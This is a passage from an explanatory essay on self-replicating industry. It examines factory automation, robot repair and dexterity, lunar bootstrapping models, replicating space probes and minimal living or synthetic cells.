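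A plant that FANUC opened near Mount Tsukuba in 2018 makes metal parts for these robots. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how robots pick workpieces out of bins, load them into machine tools, remove rough edges and feed them to a measuring machine. Driverless carts link the stages, and a conveyor takes finished parts to the robot factory next door. If a camera fails to find a workpiece, the system tries again instead of stopping.

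Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing makes 10 million phones a year, or one every 3.15 seconds. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* reports that the factory is 81 per cent automated and that people still supervise and maintain the machines. A Xiaomi representative told Bernama that about 99 per cent of the phones pass inspection.

The table combines these accounts with VnExpress's *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* and, for wiring, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

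| Job | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Pick scattered workpieces from bins (FANUC) | Load components into circuit-board machines (Xiaomi) |
| Changeovers | Change the jaws that grip a lathe's workpiece (FANUC) | Plan and set up lines for new products |
| Assembly | Build tool changers and motor-control units (FANUC) | Build spindles and fit heavy parts, with robots helping (FANUC) |
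| Inspection | Measure dimensions (FANUC) | Look for visible flaws and check screws (FANUC) |
| Soft parts | Cut, strip, splice and tape wires | Route the wires through a harness |
| Maintenance | Watch motors for early signs of failure (FANUC) | Most repairs |

Both companies also rely on suppliers. Xiaomi's factory starts with finished chips and other components. FANUC makes much more itself, casting metal, moulding plastic and building its own motors, but it still buys refined metal, chips and other parts. Robot joints need precision gears, which often come from specialists. All about automation's *Nabtesco Precision Europe GmbH* says that over 60 per cent of the world's industrial robots use Nabtesco's products. If all of FANUC's factories were moved to the Moon, they would stop when their stocks of bought materials ran out.

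### Why repair matters more for a replicator

FANUC promises to maintain its products for as long as customers use them. In Japan alone this takes about 80,000 repairs a year, according to FANUC's *Sustainability Report 2025* (2025). The company keeps 3.5 million spare parts of 19,000 types, and more than 2,300 people work in service and support worldwide.

An ordinary factory can replace a worn-out machine by ordering another. A replicator has to build the replacement itself, so if its machines fail faster than it can copy them, their number shrinks. The number grows only if each machine makes more than one working copy in its lifetime:

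R = L × (1 − f) × q / T > 1

Here L is the machine's working life, f is the share of its time it spends on repairs, q is the share of copies that work, and T is how long the machine takes to make a copy if it does nothing else.

Suppose a machine takes a year to build a copy of itself, and 90 per cent of copies work. If it never does repairs and lasts ten months, R, the average number of working copies each machine makes in its lifetime, is 0.75. A population of 1,000 would produce 750 machines in the next generation and about 56 after ten generations. Now suppose the machine spends 40 per cent of its time on repairs, and this extends its life to three years. Each copy takes 20 months instead of 12, but R rises to 1.62 and the population grows.

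If the replicator is a whole factory, the failures of its machines also add up. A factory that needs all of its 50 machines, each averaging 1,000 hours between faults, will stop every 20 hours on average. For the factory to average 30 days between stoppages, each machine would have to average 36,000 hours between faults, or about four years. Spare machines and stocks of half-finished parts would let the factory keep running through some faults. It would also need at least two repair robots, so that one could fix the other.

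Unlike an ordinary factory, a replicator can make most of its own spare parts. The spares it has to import need not weigh much. If 5 per cent of the 200 controller boards in a 20-tonne module failed each year, a year's replacements would weigh half a kilogram.

Finding the fault and fitting the part are harder. FANUC simplifies this by replacing whole units at the customer's site and repairing the old ones at a central workshop. A replicator could do the same, with robots that only swap modules. It could melt down the modules it couldn't fix, but that would waste any imported parts inside them.

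### What general-purpose robots can do so far

Breakdowns vary too much for a machine that repeats fixed movements to repair, so a replicator would probably need some general-purpose robots. Companies now make humanoid robots by the thousand. China's Unitree shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, and its rival AgiBot had built 10,000 in total by the end of March 2026, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). China's UBTech opened a factory in September 2026 that is meant to make over 10,000 a year (Le Fil Robotique, *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes*, 2026). But Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla was not yet using its Optimus robots in its factories "in a material way" (Humanoid.guide, *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*).

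Most robots in real plants move parts from one place to another. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure 02 robot ran for 1,250 hours over eleven months and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Van Tran (2026) reports that it met its target of 84 seconds per cycle and placed over 99 per cent of the parts correctly. At exactly 99 per cent accuracy, it would have misplaced about 900 parts, or one every 83 minutes of running time. In August 2026 a BMW vice-president said the robots were "still slower than humans" (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026).

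UBTech said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 humanoid robot was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. The company aims to reach 80 per cent of human efficiency by 2027. VnExpress's *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* reports that people still have to change the robot's hands when it switches tasks.

Robots do better when the job is narrow. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot called the G2 that completed 2,283 tasks without an error in eight hours at an electronics plant. On another line, it cut screw threads in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. Robots from the Chinese company Aitu separated pieces of fabric with 97 per cent success, though only for one product and one type of cloth. Aitu's general manager said the robots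 still couldn't run a whole production process without people.

Robots fail more often in new surroundings. Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, and they finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A repair robot will often face something it hasn't seen before, so this result is more relevant to repair than the 99 per cent at BMW.

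Setting up the robots also takes human work. AgiBot needed about four months to get its first workstation running at one plant, then one to two weeks for each similar one (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026)). This faster repeat setup would help a replicator, because every copy of the factory could have the same layout.

Battery life is less of a problem for robots than durability. Most humanoids work for only two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, but the Walker S2 can change its own battery. It is harder to judge whether such robots can last for years, because the 1,250 hours at BMW equal only 52 days of continuous work.

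A replicator's robots don't have to look human. Ben Armstrong of MIT told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", and General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. Wheels would be enough on the smooth floor of a purpose-built factory, and they would be easier to make and repair than legs.

### Could better AI make the robots good enough?

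Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also run robots. Remote work includes tasks that require spatial reasoning, real-time control and learning on the job, and an AI with those skills could learn to operate machinery. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and they also build underwater structures and perform surgery by remote control. If a machine can do a job with a person at the controls, automating that job only requires an AI that can take over the controls.

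In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder breaks down the work that a fully automated industrial economy would require, leaving the question of how fast it could grow to other parts of the series:

| Type of task | Share |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | Over half |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% |
| Reading instruments and inspecting things | 8% |
| Moving around and using hands | 33% |

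Half of the hands-on work is in factories, where designers can remove much of the variation. Another 32 per cent is outdoors. The remaining 18 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all work, is in maintenance and repair jobs. The series treats these jobs as particularly difficult, because breakdowns aren't routine and fixing them often requires dexterity in cramped spaces. People could do that 6 per cent in an economy that still has human workers, but a replicator without people has to do all of its own maintenance and repair, or its machines may not last long enough to copy themselves.

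#### Dexterity

The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that manipulating objects has been hard for every robotics researcher since 1961. He argues that human dexterity depends on touch, and that today's humanoid robots won't learn dexterity because their makers don't try to reproduce the roughly 17,000 touch sensors in the skin of a human hand.

Binder replies that most tasks don't need such good hands. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, can farm, weld and do construction work. A machine can also have a welding torch or screwdriver mounted directly on its arm instead of gripping one.

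This reply is fairly convincing for a replicator, whose designers can choose parts that are easy to grasp and can accept slow work. For example, they could replace some loose wiring with rigid metal strips. The reply is weaker for repair, because a damaged part may be bent, stuck or slippery. ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026) explains that once a robot hand closes around an object, cameras can't directly sense whether it is starting to slip. Engineers are adding touch sensors to fingertips for this reason. But according to *Communications of the ACM*, robot hands still fall short of human ones in precision, strength and versatility.

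#### Training data

Robots have no store of recorded movements comparable to the existing text that language models learned from. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought expects AI to automate physical tasks later than mental ones, partly because data on movement are expensive to collect. A common method is to have people steer a robot through a task many times and train a model to imitate them. The RAI Institute notes that operators who can't feel what the robot touches work more slowly, and that the trained robot copies their slow pace.

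Figure's home trials suggest that more data can help a great deal. A model trained with the company's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for one trained without them. Simulation could supply more practice, although a commenter on Binder's series objected that current simulators don't model physical contact well enough for many tasks. The commenter added that improving them mostly requires programming and physics, which AI could help with soon.

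Breakdowns are a harder case because each type may be rare. A replicator's builders could collect examples by damaging machines on Earth and having robots practise on them. Every copy would have the same design, so a repair learned on one machine would work on the rest.

#### How soon

In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said generally useful humanoids were "a few years away". In September, Brooks wrote that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years off (Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*). *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* reports that robots carrying bins at a Schaeffler car-parts factory have since roughly matched the cost of human labour. Carrying bins takes little dexterity, so this doesn't refute Brooks, but it shows that humanoids can be worth using before they have dexterous hands.

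Binder is probably right that control is a bigger obstacle than motors and grippers for most factory work. The case is less complete for work outside the factory. The series describes construction tasks as ones that look feasible for machines, but includes the caveat that they weren't checked one by one. The best evidence that robots can handle repair would be a team of them keeping a varied set of machines running for a year or more without human help.

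### Working on the Moon and Mars

Conditions in space would shorten the lives of a factory's machines. Lunar dust is sharp because no wind or water has rounded the grains, and its electric charge makes it cling to surfaces. It wore away the outer fabric of the Apollo astronauts' spacesuits and stopped some sample containers from sealing properly. In the earlier example, each machine spent 40 per cent of its time on repairs and made 1.62 working copies in three years. If dust halved its life, it would make 0.81 copies, too few to replace itself, and the population would shrink.

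In a vacuum, ordinary oil and grease slowly evaporate, and clean metal surfaces can weld together when they rub. Motors overheat more easily with no air to cool them. Large temperature swings make joints expand and shrink, which can crack solder and loosen fittings. On the other hand, steel doesn't rust in a vacuum.

A replicator could avoid much of this by keeping most of its machines in a sealed workshop under a layer of soil. Diggers, haulers and solar panels would still have to stay outside. Mars has a thin atmosphere, but machines there would also need protection from dust and cold.

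Machines can last a long time on another planet. NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in 2012 and worked for more than a decade without anyone touching it. When part of its drill failed in 2016, engineers on Earth spent over a year developing a way to drill by pushing the bit into the rock with the rover's robotic arm. But Curiosity cost about $2.5 billion and does light work. A replicator's diggers would be made from parts produced on site and would have to move many tonnes of abrasive soil.

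#### Signal delay

A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and between 6 and 44 minutes to travel to Mars and back. If a repair requires 200 small corrections, and an operator on Earth has to see the result of each one before making the next, the delay would add about 9 minutes on the Moon and three and a half days on Mars, assuming 25 minutes per round trip to Mars.

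Delays matter less in some construction work than in repair. *Builder Robots* (Singh, 2026) describes a NASA concept for a lunar landing pad in which rovers survey the site, clear the rocks, level the ground and inspect the result. If the ground isn't flat enough, they repeat the process, so a mistake wastes only time and power. A robot that strips the thread of a bolt inside a gearbox may turn a small repair into a large one.

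On Mars, therefore, the replicator would need to handle most faults itself, and on the Moon it would at least need automatic control of fast movements. The computing power needed for this looks manageable. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 1 petaflop per second, or a million billion calculations per second, though plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. At that rate, a server with eight AI chips could run about 30 robots around the clock. It would draw about 12 kilowatts, or 0.6 per cent of the power of a 2-megawatt module. Each copy would need its own imported server, shielded from radiation, which can corrupt data and damage chips.

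## Starting from a small shipment of machines

A replicator that imports its computers can still make most of its own mass. Many designers therefore propose bootstrapping, which means shipping the light, complicated parts from Earth, making the heavy, simple ones on site, and replacing the imports one by one as the factory grows.

Freitas and Merkle report that the physicist Gerard O'Neill recommended a version of this approach in 1990. O'Neill wanted to copy only "the heavy, repetitive components" of a lunar industry. Its seed would weigh less than 50 tons and consist of processing plants, workshops operated from Earth and an electromagnetic launcher for throwing material off the Moon. After seven doublings, the industry could process 100,000 tons of lunar material a year. O'Neill thought the first pilot plants could be running by 2000.

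### How imports add up

Suppose a 100-tonne factory needs 4 tonnes from Earth for every copy. After n doublings there are 2ⁿ factories, and all but the first are copies, so the total imports in tonnes are:

4 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The launch costs below assume that reaching low Earth orbit costs $1,500 per kilogram and that landing 1 kilogram on the Moon requires 4 kilograms in orbit. Both figures come from *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013).

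| Doublings | Factories | Total imports (tonnes) | Cost of launch to orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 508 | $3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,092 | $25 billion |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.2 million | $25 trillion |

The last doubling always accounts for about half the total. Seven doublings look affordable, but 20 do not, even though each factory is 96 per cent local.

A shortage of rockets would slow growth first. If Earth can send 100 tonnes a year and each factory copies itself once a year, the number of factories doubles annually until there are about 25. After that, only enough parts arrive for 25 new factories a year. If the imported parts last ten years, each factory also needs 0.4 tonnes of replacements a year, and growth stops at 250 factories. Cutting the imports each factory needs to a tenth would raise both limits tenfold, which allows only 3.3 more doublings.

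A project with a fixed goal can therefore keep importing parts indefinitely. Open-ended growth requires imports to fall to zero.

### A lunar industry that starts with 7.7 tonnes

Metzger and colleagues modelled how that might happen on the Moon. Their starting set weighs 7.7 tonnes and uses 64 kilowatts. It has five diggers, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. Together the printers make 4 kilograms of parts an hour.

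This set can't copy itself, so it builds cruder machines. The first local alloys are poor, which makes the second generation of machines 2.5 times as heavy as the originals. Later generations improve, and the team compares the process to starting with the machines of the 1700s and working forward to the present. Progress should be faster than it was on Earth because people already know how to make everything.

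| Generation | What it adds | Electronics from Earth | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | All, inside finished machines | People, remotely or at an outpost |
| 2 | Larger amounts of the same materials | All, as ready-made boxes | People, remotely |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, the simplest electronic components | Nearly all | People, remotely |
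| 3 | Circuit boards, more chemicals, simple fabrics | 10%, including all chips | People, with trials of autonomy |
| 4 | Large machines, including some for making chips | 5% | Robots under close supervision |
| 5 | Chips and complete robots | 1% | Robots under loose supervision |
| 6 | Everything else | None | Robots, almost entirely |

Earth also supplies whole robots at first. From the third generation on, machines on the Moon make the robots' frames, while Earth sends the cameras, computers, motors and sensors. The third generation's output includes 80 tonnes of construction equipment to put up the dust-free buildings that chip making needs.

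The team ran two main versions, with a new generation every two years. In the first, the printers work at full speed. This version needs a total of 41 tonnes landed from Earth, and its sixth generation has 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. In the second, the factory runs at half speed until it no longer needs imports. This version needs only 12 tonnes from Earth, about 4 of them after the starting set, and ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots.

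In the slower version, the equipment stays near 100 tonnes for several generations before it grows rapidly. Metzger and colleagues note that this is also the mass of the seed in NASA's 1980 design. The match only weakly supports either figure, because both depend on rough estimates and Metzger's team chose when to limit production.

They estimate that independence would take about 20 years. Metzger's later article, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), says that establishing the industry will take "several decades". That seems more realistic, because the schedule depends heavily on a few uncertain inputs.

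#### Why it need never copy itself

Metzger and colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator", which they reserve for a complete set of machines in one place that builds another complete set somewhere else. The industry they describe might never do that, even with full closure, because each generation can build something better than itself. It could also spread over several sites, with a single laboratory making chips for all of them. Industry on Earth works this way, without any business copying itself.

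This lets the machines in a network share one chip plant, which a lone replicator would have to carry and would hardly use. But the sixth generation would still be a replicator in the broader sense, because its machines could together build a copy of each.

A self-replicating industry might not be compact, though. The 7.7-tonne set of machines that fits on a rocket can't reproduce, and the industry that can weighs at least 156 tonnes. In the model, the fifth generation does send a smaller seed, of 72 tonnes, to the asteroid belt in six spacecraft, but the team doesn't list its contents.

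### How the result depends on its assumptions

Printer speed matters most. The main runs use a speed of 0.5 kilograms an hour, but commercial printers at the time printed 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds, a generation of machines might have to work for ten years to produce the next one. During that time the machines would wear out, and the operators on Earth would have to be paid.

In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) recalculated the starting set's yearly output under less favourable conditions, including 20 per cent of parts failing inspection, which the original model doesn't consider. The last column below shows how many years the set would take to produce 19 tonnes, the approximate mass of a second-generation set. These times are slightly too long, because Earth would supply the electronics and robots.

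| Change | Usable parts per year (tonnes) | Time to make the next set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 9 months |
| 20% of parts fail inspection | 19.6 | 12 months |
| Sunlight 40% of the time instead of 70% | 14.0 | 16 months |
| Printers make 0.1 kg an hour instead of 0.5 | 4.9 | 4 years |
| All three | 2.2 | 8½ years |

These differences compound over the generations. In the original model, if the site is in sunlight 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, the final industry is less than a tenth as large. Reaching 70 per cent requires a site on one of the few polar peaks that are in sunlight most of the time.

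Adding printers speeds up copying only up to a point, because the extra printers have to be copied too. A 300-kilogram printer that prints 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70 per cent of the time needs nearly six months to print its own weight. The paper gives three months, but its figures work out to six. If the whole copy weighs 2.5 times as much as the printers making it, printing it takes 15 months, however many printers there are.

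Faster printers exist, but they are heavy. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* lists a 97-kilogram metal printer that prints 16 cubic centimetres an hour, or about 0.12 kilograms of steel. A 1,100-kilogram one prints roughly 0.4 to 0.9 kilograms an hour. The model's printers weigh 188 or 319 kilograms, so 0.5 kilograms an hour is a realistic speed for a machine three to six times as heavy. Metzger and colleagues suggest a better solution, which is to print moulds and cast the parts in iron or aluminium. They expect casting to produce a kilogram an hour.

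The mass that has to be landed from Earth also depends on how fast the robots work. The model assumes that an average machine takes four to eight robot-weeks to assemble. If the robots are three times as fast, the landed mass is about 12 tonnes. If they are a third as fast, it is 83 tonnes, because more robots have to come from Earth early on. The alternative to sending more robots is to let the work take six to eight years longer.

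### A probe that makes two thirds of itself

*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) applies the same strategy to a spacecraft about the size of a very large suitcase, not counting its 18 square metres of solar panels. A robot arm would collect material from asteroids. A 5-kilogram printer would shape a clay of metal powder and organic binder into parts, which the probe would heat until the powder fused. The arm would then assemble the parts.

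| Carried from Earth | Made on site |
|---|---|
| Computers, chips, sensors and radios | Frames, brackets and connectors |
| Solar cells | Supports for the solar panels |
| Cables and the electrical parts of motors | Mechanical parts of the arm, printer and thrusters |
| Lasers and optics | Antennas |

The probe weighs 70 kilograms and would make 47 kilograms of each copy, or 67 per cent, which Borgue and Hein round to 70 per cent. It also carries the other 23 kilograms for each copy as imported parts, so it must stop replicating when they run out.

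The closure figure makes the design look more useful than it is. Of the 47 kilograms, 45 are the mining and manufacturing equipment, which an ordinary probe wouldn't need. An ordinary probe with the same instruments would weigh 25 kilograms, so each copy saves only 2 kilograms of launch mass. The launch masses are equal when:

70 + 23n = 25 × (n + 1)

This gives 22.5, so copying would pay off from the 23rd copy. Borgue and Hein put the break-even point at about 17 copies, or seven if the probe could make 75 per cent of itself. Either way, the benefit depends on a few kilograms of electronics and solar cells. They compared only launch costs, and a self-replicating probe would probably cost more to develop.

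They thought such a probe could fly within ten years, though they rated asteroid mining and metal printing in weightlessness as immature. They left the details of the copying process to later work. One difficulty is that the metal powder would come from metallic asteroids and the binder from carbon-rich ones, so a probe might have to visit both kinds to make a single copy.

### Factories that people run

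*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* proposes a factory that people would control throughout. Operators would run a factory on the Moon from tens of thousands of computers on Earth. Astronauts would run it on site on Mercury, Mars or an asteroid, where signals from Earth take too long. The factory "doubles" when its mass, power and output of machines all double, even if it hasn't made an exact copy of itself. The crew would grow by slightly less than a factor of two with each doubling.

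The proposal estimates speed by how long a machine takes to produce its own weight. Manufacturers' figures give two days for a 25-ton machine that makes steel pipe and 10 to 26 days for machines that make nuts. Since most parts pass through several machines, the total comes to 12 to 20 days. These figures cover only the shaping of already refined metal, and they don't show that a pipe machine can make the parts of another pipe machine.

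The proposal doesn't give the mass of the first factory, but we can estimate it from the several million tons of equipment projected after 10 to 12 doublings. If "several million" means 3 million, the factory would start at about 700 to 3,000 tons, around a hundred times the starting set of Metzger and colleagues or more. The factory would also keep importing complicated machinery, and shipments from Earth might even increase once rapid growth began.

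#### Working through the delay

Metzger and colleagues would handle the signal delay to the Moon by having operators work in a virtual copy of the site while the real robots imitated them. Turyshev calculates that an operator can't reliably control movements faster than about one cycle every 20 seconds with this delay. The robot itself therefore has to limit its grip and avoid collisions, while the operator sets goals and approves risky steps.

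The number of operators also limits growth. In an example from Turyshev, 100 robots that each need half an hour of help a day take up 50 hours of operators' time. At that rate, the 100,000 robots in the fast version of the lunar model would need 6,250 people working eight-hour shifts every day, so the model needs robots that can work alone by its later generations.

#### One clever machine and many simple ones

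*Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing*, from Space Settlement Progress, describes a smaller start proposed by Velin Yordanov and Georgi Sotirov of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences. Their seed weighs 1.5 tonnes, including an 850-kilogram nuclear power plant. A central machine holds nearly all the imported electronics and builds 15-kilogram worker robots. Each worker follows instructions recorded on a strip of aluminium film, like the piano roll that Minnick and colleagues adapted. In the best case, 95 per cent of a worker's mass would come from local material, so 100 workers would need only 75 kilograms from Earth.

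In simulations with 40 kilowatts of electricity, the factory built nine workers. With 20 to 30 kilowatts, it built none in the first 30 days. Potassium also limited production, because the workers' batteries need it and the factory could extract only about 150 grams a day. In one test, Yordanov and Sotirov made the motors fail more often and disabled the rover that rescues broken workers. The factory built six workers, and all of them eventually stopped working.

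The workers can't build another central machine, so the system as described grows without replicating. If the central machine fails, everything stops. The designers also chose the simulation's values for reactor mass, material yields and reliability.

### What designers have measured and what they have assumed

The model of Metzger and colleagues rests partly on hardware:

| Input | Value | Basis |
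|---|---|---|
| Mass of a digger | 89 kg | Design studies and field tests of lunar diggers on Earth |
| Chemical plants | 763 kg each | Field tests for oxygen; designs and industrial experience for the rest |
| Solar-cell maker | 188 kg | Earlier design studies |
| Printer speed | 0.5 kg an hour | Assumed |
| Extra mass of second-generation machines | 2.5 times | Assumed |
| Assembly time | 4–8 robot-weeks per machine | Assumed |
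| Electronics made on the Moon, generations 3–6 | 90–100% | Targets |

Later tests support the digging figures. Turyshev cites a 67-kilogram NASA prototype, and tests of another digger which imply that it can dig 172 kilograms of soil an hour and haul it 10 metres. The whole starting set needs only 20 kilograms an hour. But the tested figures are mostly for digging and making oxygen. Whether the industry can reproduce depends on making parts, assembling them and replacing imported electronics, and the figures for those steps are assumed.

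Local manufacturing could be worthwhile before anyone settles those questions. Turyshev's example, whose inputs are also assumptions, is a plant that weighs 123 tonnes with its power supply and makes 100 tonnes of products a year. Over ten years, the plant and its supplies would take 284 tonnes of shipments, compared with 1,000 tonnes to import the products. A three-year start-up would raise the plant's shipments to 419 tonnes. Without that slow start, local manufacturing would save 72 per cent of the shipped mass, but only 29 per cent if local products, like the second-generation machines, had to be 2.5 times as heavy as imported ones to do the same job.

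#### What a first trial would have to show

Turyshev argues that the decisive measurement is how many usable parts a plant makes over a complete working cycle, after losses from darkness, breakdowns and rejected parts. The next step is to show that those parts can become working equipment.

A digger, a refinery, a printer and some robots could test both by building a second printer from lunar soil and imported electronics. If the original weighed 300 kilograms and the copy 2.5 times as much, the first printer would have to make 750 kilograms of parts, which would take three months at 0.5 kilograms an hour, or 15 months at 0.1. The second printer would then have to make parts that passed the same inspection.

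The team should also test whether the robots can repair one another after deliberate faults, including a loss of contact with Earth, as Turyshev proposes. The team would have to record every kilogram of chemicals, spare parts and measuring tools from Earth, along with every hour of human help. Otherwise it could report high closure for a trial that depended on uncounted supplies.

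## Living cells and molecular machines as compact replicators

Every replicator that engineers have built depends on ready-made parts. The ocean bacterium *Prochlorococcus*, only 0.6 micrometres across, copies itself using sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. It carries out every step from raw material to finished copy and generates its own power, so it shows that a compact replicator is physically possible.

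Zinser, Lindell and colleagues (2009), in *Choreography of the Transcriptome, Photophysiology, and Cell Cycle of a Minimal Photoautotroph*, grew *Prochlorococcus* under lamps that imitated day and night, and it doubled about once a day. An average cell contains 53 femtograms of carbon (a femtogram is a quadrillionth of a gram). The cells took in about 82 femtograms a day, so they lost roughly a third of their intake.

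Other photosynthetic microbes copy themselves much faster. *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis* (Yu, Liberton and colleagues, 2015) describes one that doubles in 1.9 hours at 41 °C, given constant strong light and extra carbon dioxide. It is over 2 micrometres long and doesn't need to be supplied with vitamins or with parts it can't make itself.

*Prochlorococcus* carries a short description of itself. According to *Design and development of synthetic microbial platform cells for bioenergy*, one strain's genome has 1.66 million DNA letters and codes for 1,717 proteins. At two bits per letter, that is 3.3 million bits, compared with an estimated 272 billion for NASA's 1980 lunar factory. The genome can be so short partly because it doesn't specify where each part goes.

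### Why a cell can be so small

A cell makes all its proteins with one type of machine, the ribosome, whereas a factory needs different machines to make gears, wire and chips. The ribosome is about 25 nanometres across. It reads an RNA copy of a gene and links amino acids, of 20 standard types, into a chain. Proteins do most of the cell's other work, including making its membrane and copying its DNA.

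Ribosomes are always in use, unlike a lone replicator's chip-making machine, and much of what they do is make more ribosomes. The biophysicist Jamie Williamson says in Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive* that about a third of the ribosomes in bacteria are making ribosome parts.

The cell also does most of its assembly without robot arms. A protein chain usually folds into shape by itself, sometimes with help from other proteins. Random motion then carries the protein around the cell until it meets the parts it fits.

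This works only over short distances, because drift time grows with the square of the distance. A typical protein drifts 1 micrometre in about a sixtieth of a second. By the same rule, it would take about 500 years to drift a metre. A machine the size of a room therefore needs something to carry its parts.

Replicators also have a minimum size. Freitas and Merkle report that a panel of biologists put the minimum for a free-living cell with modern biochemistry at 250 to 450 proteins, which would fit in a sphere 250 to 300 nanometres across. Freitas and Merkle doubt that a fully autonomous mechanical replicator could be much smaller than 100 nanometres, but nobody has designed one in enough detail to check.

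### A cell with few genes to spare

In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium called JCVI-syn3.0 by removing genes from a related bacterium until almost every remaining gene was necessary for normal growth. *Robust and highly efficient transformation method for a minimal mycoplasma cell* reports that the genome has 531,000 DNA letters and 473 genes, making it the smallest of any bacterium that people can grow in culture. About 15 per cent of the bacterium's proteins have unknown functions, according to *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*.

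The cell needs so few genes because people feed it a rich broth. Gan, Scarpelli and Exterkate (2025), in *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells*, note that it can't make many essential molecules. *Prochlorococcus* has about 1,250 more genes, many of which let it start from simpler materials. The comparison is rough, because the two organisms differ in other ways, but the parts a replicator needs clearly depend on its feedstock.

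The researchers also started with a living cell. They built the genome chemically and transplanted it into another bacterium, where it took over the ribosomes and membrane. In a later experiment, a team used a drug to destroy the recipient cells' genomes before the transplant, and the new genome revived the dead cells. The revival still required a complete set of cell machinery made by an earlier cell.

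### Building a cell from purified parts

*Towards synthesis of a minimal cell* (2006) proposed assembling a replicating system from purified components and feeding it only small molecules. The nearest attempt so far is SpudCell, which Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and colleagues at the University of Minnesota announced in July 2026. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* describes a fatty bubble filled with DNA, enzymes and other molecules. Its life cycle has three parts:

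1. Copy. An enzyme duplicates the genome, which has 90,300 letters on seven separate rings of DNA.
2. Feed. The cell makes a protein that sits in its membrane and attracts smaller "feeder" bubbles. These merge with the cell and deliver supplies.
3. Divide. Proteins crowd onto the membrane and push against one another until it bends and splits.

SpudCell's genome codes for 31 of the 36 proteins that the cell uses, along with ribosomes, to turn genes into proteins. In *SpudCell, what is that?*, Calles notes that the cell can't make its ribosomes, its membrane, the most abundant of those 36 proteins, or the small RNAs that bring amino acids to the ribosomes. It also relies on outside proteins to divide, and in most of the evolution experiments the team divided the cells by forcing them through tiny pores. Calles concludes that SpudCell grows but doesn't reproduce.

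After five rounds, only about 30 per cent of the cells still had all seven rings of DNA. SpudCell has no equivalent of von Neumann's controller, so each ring ends up in one daughter cell or the other by chance. Its ribosomes, which come from the gut bacterium *E. coli*, also run down or become too dilute, according to Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*.

Other groups are working on the missing parts. In *PURE makes PURE*, Mottaghi and Maerkl (2026) used a mixture of ribosomes and 36 purified proteins, similar to the one inside SpudCell, to make new copies of all 36. The new proteins, once purified and concentrated, worked in a second batch. But 350 micrograms of the original proteins produced only 28 micrograms of new ones, or 8 per cent. If each generation had the same yield, the third would have 0.6 per cent of the original amount. The mixture would have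 to become more than 12 times as productive just to replace its own proteins.

*Continuous in situ synthesis of a complete set of tRNAs* (2025) reports making all the small RNAs that carry amino acids. *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* (Restrepo Sierra, Ramirez Gomez and colleagues, 2026) describes building bubbles that copy a genome encoding six proteins and make membrane material.

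Ribosomes remain the hardest part to make. Avidan, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Biogenesis of Early and Late Assembly Intermediates*, tried to make the larger of a ribosome's two subunits from its genes. The 33 proteins and two RNA strands began to assemble, and adding genes for six helper proteins took the assembly further but did not complete it. Researchers have built working ribosomes from newly made parts, but in extracts of *E. coli*, which contain helpers that nobody has fully identified.

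Ribosomes pose roughly the same problem for a synthetic cell as chips do for a lunar factory, since both are easy to import and very hard to make. But every living cell already makes ribosomes, so biologists know that a system this small can make them.

### RNA and DNA that copy themselves

Some researchers are looking for a replicator simpler than a cell. RNA can carry information, as DNA does, and speed up reactions, as proteins do, so one RNA molecule might serve as both the description and the machine.

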